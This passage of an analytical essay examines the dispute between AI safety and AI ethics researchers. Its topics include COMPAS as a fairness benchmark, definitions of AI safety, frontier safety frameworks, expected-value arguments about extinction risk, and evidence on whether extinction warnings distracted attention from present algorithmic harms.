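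Data preparation causes further losses. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 papers. Researchers often dropped small groups or merged them into "other", commonly because comparing two groups is simpler than comparing several. Simson and colleagues used COMPAS as their case study. Keeping only the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's two-year file, as Chouldechova did, removes 1,064 of 7,214 people, or 15 percent. This doesn't affect a theorem about two groups, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to show that a method protects minorities, because the smallest minorities are missing. None of the 36 datasets recorded religion. A few recorded disability, but no paper used them to study it.

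The most recent fairness research still uses COMPAS. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) reports that studies commonly rely on it and two older datasets, one on income and one on German borrowers, and offers a collection of 136 test scenarios as an alternative. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which covers software engineering, gives COMPAS a count of 30 and finds that the income and credit datasets are even more popular. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), from January, uses COMPAS as one of four "well-studied" benchmarks, in a version supplied with a software toolkit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), from September, criticizes researchers for mostly testing on one familiar dataset at a time, and uses COMPAS for one of its own eight evaluations.

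None of these works tracks the yearly share of fairness papers that use COMPAS. That share may have fallen as the field grew, but researchers clearly kept using COMPAS after the criticism.

Some researchers still use the data to study criminal justice itself. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds that regression models like COMPAS amplify the racial bias in the data, and that correcting for bias does not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. This returns to the question ProPublica raised, but the study also draws lessons about AI decisions in general from one county's records. Bao and colleagues had also warned against drawing broad conclusions from such data.

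### Detachment compared with silence

Safety writers were therefore not the only ones to use COMPAS with detachment, and some fairness papers do worse on the test for instrumental use than Anthropic's 2022 experiment did. A paper that tries out a fairness algorithm on COMPAS can usually pass the test by presenting the algorithm as a remedy, but researchers who say the experiment is only for comparison give up that defense. Ganguli and colleagues, who ran the Anthropic experiment, at least opposed using machine learning to predict reoffending.

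The people who criticized safety research were mostly not the people benchmarking algorithms on COMPAS, so it would be unfair to call the critics hypocrites on this evidence. Birhane and colleagues objected both to speculation about superintelligence and to reducing fairness to a formula, because they thought each loses sight of the people harmed.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness and later left the field, thinks even the research that examined COMPAS was too narrow. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. There are objections to detaining people of any race for crimes they have not committed, but the reporters, researchers and campaigners all focused mainly on disparity. Narayanan concludes that the fairness movement has done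 very little to prevent harm from automated decisions, though he credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with a few successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener.

The history of COMPAS as a benchmark also weakens the claim that safety writers should have used real failures instead of invented ones. A real example improves an argument only if the writer keeps enough of its context to learn from it. Some researchers used COMPAS, a real case, and still treated "high risk" as a good outcome for the defendant. Bao and colleagues preferred a simulation to using a real case this way, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed a simulated room for testing side effects.

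The claim that AI safety writing omitted documented harms still holds, even though fairness researchers misused the COMPAS data. They misused it because they were working on the case, and that work also produced Chouldechova's theorem, Barenstein's discovery of the error in the data file and Fogliato's work on arrests. Everitt and colleagues' safety review did not point readers to any research of this kind. Silva and Oduro's comparison of abstracts also supports the claim, as ethics papers mentioned harm to people far more often than safety papers did.

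Fairness researchers also published criticism of how their field used COMPAS at their own conferences, where anyone planning to use it could find the criticism. A safety writer who borrowed the example without reading that literature would probably have repeated the mistakes it describes.

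## Safety researchers' replies on scope and priority

Safety researchers and others who warn of catastrophic risk have given their critics four main replies: fields specialize, AI safety properly defined already includes bias, extinction would be worse than discrimination, and warnings about extinction take nothing away from work on present harms. These replies are about what people study and worry about, so they do little to explain why an author would use an invented example when a real one was available.

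### Specialists and what they read

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, defended specialization on the American news program Democracy Now! in June 2023. Tawana Petty, policy director of the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, had just complained that the mostly white men now warning about future AI had ignored the women who had warned about existing harms for years. In the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, Tegmark says he strongly supports everything Petty said, but he compares choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, made the same comparison using heart disease as an example.

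The comparison with medical specialties is a good defense of dividing up research. A stroke specialist who never studies tumors isn't showing contempt for cancer patients, and both stroke and cancer patients probably do better than if every doctor studied everything. AI ethics researchers specialize too, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that they referred to safety research even less often than safety researchers referred to ethics research.

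Specialization is a weaker excuse for not citing research on documented harms than for not doing it. Research on courts takes years, but anyone can read ProPublica's account of its method in an afternoon. Specialists also cite each other where their subjects overlap, so someone studying strokes in cancer patients will cite work on both. Specialization excuses the missing citations in Everitt and colleagues' section on corrigibility, but not those in Hendrycks and colleagues' discussion of calibration.

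The boundary between AI safety and fairness research can help explain why safety writing omitted documented harms, though it doesn't excuse the omission. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that boundaries between fields affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which research they take seriously. Someone trained entirely by safety researchers might never hear of Chouldechova's theorem, and a reviewer with the same training wouldn't notice that it was missing, even if neither of them looked down on fairness research.

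Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that boundaries affect whom politicians and the public treat as experts. This gives the critics their best response to the comparison with medicine, which assumes that a hospital consults both kinds of specialist. If a government wants advice on AI and asks only people in "AI safety", the definition of safety determines whose advice it gets. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers also defended their focus as a division of labor, saying that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias. That is sensible for dangers that cross borders, but it helps a defendant with a mistaken risk score only if his own government acts on bias.

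Some critics think safety researchers' silence about documented harms showed indifference. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI taking over. In an interview with CNN (2023) that May, Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out. Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his, and that it was easier to speak up after leaving the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there.

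Specialization is a weak answer to Mitchell, since defending a colleague doesn't require expertise in that colleague's subject. But her complaint is about how Hinton behaved at work. He said in 2023 that he had only recently come to think machines might soon surpass people, so his silence in 2020 is little evidence about those writing about AI safety at the time.

Bengio rejected Petty's accusation outright. He said he had worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI centered on ethics and social injustice, and had created a group devoted to human rights at his research center. Like Hinton, he had become alarmed about advanced AI only a few months earlier. His record is a counterexample to any claim that everyone who warned about extinction had ignored present harms.

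### The concept people profess and the concept they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, which counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on biased algorithms qualifies, and they cite *Gender Shades* as an example.

They think many safety researchers would accept this definition but don't follow it in practice. To explain how, they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they classify cases. For example, a manager may believe she promotes people on merit (her manifest concept) when she in fact promotes whoever stays latest at the office (her operative concept).

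Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to general definitions for the manifest concept of AI safety, including the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" about unintended and harmful behavior. For the operative concept, they point to what researchers and organizations present as the field's purpose. The Alignment Forum says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins his introductory series on the site with machines much more intelligent than people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the view that safety is wholly or mainly about such dangers the Catastrophic Conception. They say that researchers who hold it often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to safety or outside it.

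This evidence doesn't quite establish an operative concept, because a mission statement is something people profess. The best evidence of the concept they apply would be their decisions about which papers to accept, whom to hire and which projects to fund. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote several definitions but don't count any such decisions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain what unites the research everyone already counts as AI safety, and should help to reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception explains this unity poorly because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for interpreting a model or making it harder to attack work in much the same way whether the concern is insults or bombs. They note that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the training data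 contained both.

Some safety researchers imagine two safety communities, one that chooses projects solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent and another that considers only catastrophic harm. They argue that the first should prevent more harm, because it never rejects a good project for addressing the wrong kind. They also argue that the second creates a form of gatekeeping. If two teams ran nearly identical experiments on today's models, only the team that said its results would carry over to future systems would count as doing safety research.

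The comparison is too favorable to the broad community because it assumes that people can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. It also leaves out work done outside each safety community. If ethics researchers are already working on discrimination, that work can still get done when the safety community is narrow. The narrow definition does damage only if separating the two fields has drawbacks, such as lost insights or experts whom nobody consults. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it has both, and the overlap between the two fields' problems makes this plausible.

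Someone worried about extinction might object that the broad definition would draw effort away from the gravest danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would still come first, but only if it prevented the most harm, and they suspect that it would not always do so. Under the broad definition, people could still disagree about priorities, but they would have to argue about the size of the harms instead of the name of the field.

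If AI safety has always properly included discrimination, as the definition implies, a survey of the field should cover it. That makes the omission from Everitt and colleagues' 2018 review look worse, because they could otherwise say that discrimination was another field's subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede more to the critics than they deny. They say that safety researchers have often treated bias as marginal and call the situation unfortunate. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

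The definition also covers less of AI ethics than it seems to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on who may legitimately hold power because it isn't mainly about reducing harm. They say work on accountability is primarily about justice for people already harmed, and that helping someone challenge an automated decision doesn't necessarily prevent future harm. In a footnote, they add that safety researchers assume a given outcome is harmful and measurable, so work that questions these assumptions often falls outside the field.

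Under that broad definition, an audit like *Gender Shades* is safety research, but the argument between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS is a borderline case, because both sides could count the errors but disagreed about which differences were unfair. A safety researcher could accept the definition and still leave out the part of the dispute she could learn the most from. The definition would offer even less to critics such as the AI Now Institute, whose main concern is the industry's power.

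### The breadth of research and the scope of company rules

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reply with a systematic review of safety research, most of it peer-reviewed. They found a wide range of motivations and a wide range of risks, which arise at every stage of an AI system's life. They argue that this breadth contradicts the common view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, and they propose treating AI safety as part of the safety of technology in general.

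This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses safety research as speculation about extinction, but a field can be broad without covering discrimination. Researchers may study models that fail on unfamiliar images, leak data or are vulnerable to attack without checking whether the failures harm some groups of people more than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's later comparison suggests that safety papers seldom examine this, at least for race. The review also covered mostly peer-reviewed work, while many of the best-known arguments about extinction appeared in books, reports and forum posts, so a critic who had those in mind could accept all of the review's findings.

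*AI Safety for Everyone* and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper both favor including more kinds of research in AI safety, but they might draw the field's boundary differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn against defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because this would exclude philosophical and political work that doesn't use engineers' methods. Their objection doesn't apply to someone who only wants AI researchers to learn from other industries. The difference is important for COMPAS because engineers can use their methods to find hazards and estimate how often they will occur, but not to determine whether a court should punish people according to a prediction.

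Companies' safety rules are narrower than either of these definitions. Many developers of the most advanced models publish a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model comes too close to a critical level of ability. Silva and Oduro describe these frameworks as concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, such as a model performing much worse for one racial group in housing, employment or criminal justice.

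Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use without bad intent, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples suggest that companies can include discrimination in their frameworks. However, committee review is a milder response than withholding a model, and the existence of a rule doesn't show how often anyone has used it.

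Companies have a reasonable defense for usually leaving discrimination out of their frameworks. The frameworks rely on thresholds, which suit abilities that a model either has or lacks, such as guiding an amateur through making a weapon. Discrimination is usually a matter of degree and depends on what customers do with the model. To set a threshold for unequal errors, a company would first have to choose which errors to count, the question that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. Companies may also deal with discrimination under other policies. Several American agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had issued statements on algorithmic discrimination by June 2023, as Petty pointed out on Democracy Now!

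The critics can answer that the difficulty of choosing a measure is a reason to choose one publicly, as companies already do for cyberattacks. They can also cite Silva and Oduro, who argue that the frameworks determine which tests companies build, and that those tests influence which studies researchers can get funded and published. If that is right, leaving discrimination out of a framework also affects research outside the company that wrote it.

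The frameworks are better evidence for judging the reply about scope than general definitions are, because they commit a company to spending time and perhaps delaying a product. According to Silva and Oduro, most companies apply something close to the Catastrophic Conception when they decide what must trigger safeguards. It is hard to tell critics that safety already includes discrimination when most of the industry's main safety documents don't require anyone to act on it, though this doesn't mean the companies' researchers are indifferent to bias.

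### Tegmark, Hinton and the argument from stakes

Critics often quote Tegmark and Hinton as saying that extinction matters more than discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote Tegmark's statement on Democracy Now! that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They leave out the earlier part of the same answer, in which he endorsed Petty's concerns and refused to choose between the two kinds of risk. He also said that society had the resources to deal with "all the crucial social justice issues" while preventing extinction.

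Tegmark's sentence is literally true, because humanity has to survive to solve any other problem. But it doesn't follow that the next hour of work is best spent on preventing extinction, just as the need for air doesn't make air the best thing to spend money on. Preventing extinction can also depend on solving other problems. On the same program, Bengio argued that if AI destabilized democracy, people would be less able to deal with existential risk. Someone could make the same argument about courts that the public no longer trusts.

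When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru and other whistleblowers, he said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Eight weeks later, at a technology conference in Toronto, he listed bias among the other harms of AI. Hemmadi (2023), in *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’*, reports that Hinton acknowledged bias as a current problem but thought it "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things". Hinton said the aim should be a system much less biased than whatever it replaces, rather than one with no bias.

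Neither man set out a full argument in these interviews, but a reasonable version has five premises:

- **Probability.** There is a real chance that advanced AI will escape human control with catastrophic results.
- **Scale.** Such a catastrophe could kill or disempower everyone, while present harms affect fewer people or affect them less severely.
- **Tractability.** Work done now can reduce the danger.
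- **Neglect.** An extra person working on the danger would achieve more than an extra person working on present harms.
- **Totals.** The right way to choose is to add up the expected harm that each option prevents, whoever suffers it.

If 8 billion people are alive, each with about 40 years left, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by *d* would save on average *d* × 8 billion × 40 years of life. A reform of risk scoring that spared 500 people a year three months in jail each, for 20 years, would prevent 2,500 years of custody. If a year in jail is half as bad as a year lost to death, the reform would be worth 1,250 years of life.

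The two projects are equally valuable if *d* is about one in 250 million. The research is the better choice if it lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is worth 3,200 years, but not if it lowers it by one in a billion, which is worth 320. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the comparison depends on *d*, which nobody can measure. Two careful people could easily disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. Because the calculation leaves out future generations, a person doesn't have to be a longtermist to find the argument persuasive, but does have to be fairly confident that the research will work.

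In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public should assess risks, discusses the editors as an example of critics who want to set existential risk aside. But a possible future disaster is an actual risk if it has a meaningful chance of happening. To justify setting it aside, the editors needed to show that the chance is negligible or that nothing useful can be done about it yet.

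A better objection is that the same method would support spending money on almost any imagined apocalypse, since anyone can get a large number by multiplying a guess by 8 billion. People who use the argument should therefore give the public some evidence for their guess. Critics who say that present harms are worse in total also need an estimate and evidence for it.

If bias is easier to fix, as Hinton's remark suggests, an hour spent on it should achieve more, which is a reason to fix it first. The remark supports working on takeover instead only if other people will fix bias without further help. In June 2023, seven years after ProPublica's investigation, researchers were still arguing about which error rates a score should equalize. The standard "less biased than what it's replacing" doesn't settle that argument, because a score may be less biased than a judge by one measure and more biased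 by another. COMPAS had no clear advantage even over the untrained people in the experiment from which Ganguli and colleagues took their wording.

The critics' most important objection is to the last premise, that only totals count. In expected deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals the certain deaths of 8,000 people. The total is also the same whether those 8,000 are chosen at random or belong to a group that earlier policies have harmed, though many people think this should make a difference. When the same group is more likely to be falsely arrested, refused credit and given poor medical care, each harm makes the next one harder to recover from, so adding them up separately understates the damage. A person can accept all the probabilities in the argument and still give extra weight to such harm.

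Priorities also depend on responsibility. A company that sells a defective face classifier is harming its customers' customers now, and it has a duty to stop regardless of what else its engineers could do with their time. A driver who has hit someone can't leave the scene because he is on his way to volunteer at a hospital. This is a strong objection when companies use the argument from stakes to excuse their own products, but it applies less to an independent researcher who has never built a risk score and is deciding what to study.

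Silva and Oduro go further and dispute the word "catastrophe", arguing that what counts as one depends on who defines it. They argue that anti-Blackness is catastrophic because it served to justify slavery and colonialism and still leads society to accept Black deaths. Slavery was a catastrophe by any count of the people it harmed, but it is less clear that every algorithm with a racial disparity belongs in the same category. The comparison also doesn't show how many people current systems harm, or how badly. But it does show a bias in the usual definitions. A definition that recognizes only large, sudden events will miss a harm that kills the same number of people over 50 years.

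### Whether warnings about extinction distracted anyone

Tegmark and Bengio said that people need not choose between the risks. Whether people do choose is an empirical question, but critics and defenders mostly answered it with assertions. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the question in three experiments, published in *PNAS* as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

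Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in online surveys. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others emphasized its benefits. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterward. They found that people were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones, and that headlines about existential risk did not distract people from the immediate harms.

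The samples were large, and comparing people who saw different headlines is a better way to find a cause than tracking opinions over time, when other news may also change them. The results make it unlikely that a frightening headline stops an ordinary reader from thinking about discrimination. They also fit the cancer comparison, since people can evidently worry about two things at once.

But a survey respondent can say she is very concerned about both risks without giving anything up, while an official with one free hour in a hearing has to choose between them. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk would have been closer to what the critics meant. The critics were also mainly concerned about lawmakers, funders and researchers, not the general public. Reading a headline in a survey is also little exposure compared with months of news coverage and meetings with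 the heads of AI companies.

Some funding for work on AI's present harms grew after the many warnings about extinction in spring 2023. The Ford Foundation, a major supporter of AI ethics organizations, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on efforts that focus on AI's present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after that spring.

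Governments also continued to address documented algorithmic harms. When the White House summoned the heads of AI companies in May 2023, officials said the discussion would cover both near-term and long-term risks, Fortune reported. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. The British summit is the clearest counterexample, because it had a limited number of sessions and devoted most of those on risk to catastrophe-related subjects.

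All of this counts against the strongest version of the distraction claim, which is that concern about extinction left less money and attention for present harms than before. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that present harms received less than they would have without the warnings. If funding for work on present harms would have grown from $10 million to $15 million in a year without the warnings, but grew to only $12 million with them, the warnings would have cost the field $3 million even though its budget rose. The warnings could also have helped the field, if people who came to fear AI because of them then took an interest in its other dangers. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions announced in August 2023 may have been made before the spring.

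The experiments and grants don't show what happened to research agendas. That would require knowing which problems doctoral students and company researchers would have chosen if fewer people had been talking about extinction. The growth of safety research is not enough to establish this. In Silva and Oduro's collection, safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, but the total number of papers nearly tripled. The new safety researchers might otherwise have studied discrimination or ways to make image generators faster.

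A tradeoff between the two kinds of work is most likely inside companies, where one executive may decide how many people to hire for each. Petty said on Democracy Now! that companies had dismissed their ethics departments, and Lazar and Nelson made a similar complaint about "trust and safety" teams. A researcher could test whether these cuts are connected to fears of extinction by checking whether companies that expanded their safety teams cut ethics staff more than other companies did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to merge the two teams would make this harder to check, because a company could move people from one subject to the other without announcing a layoff.
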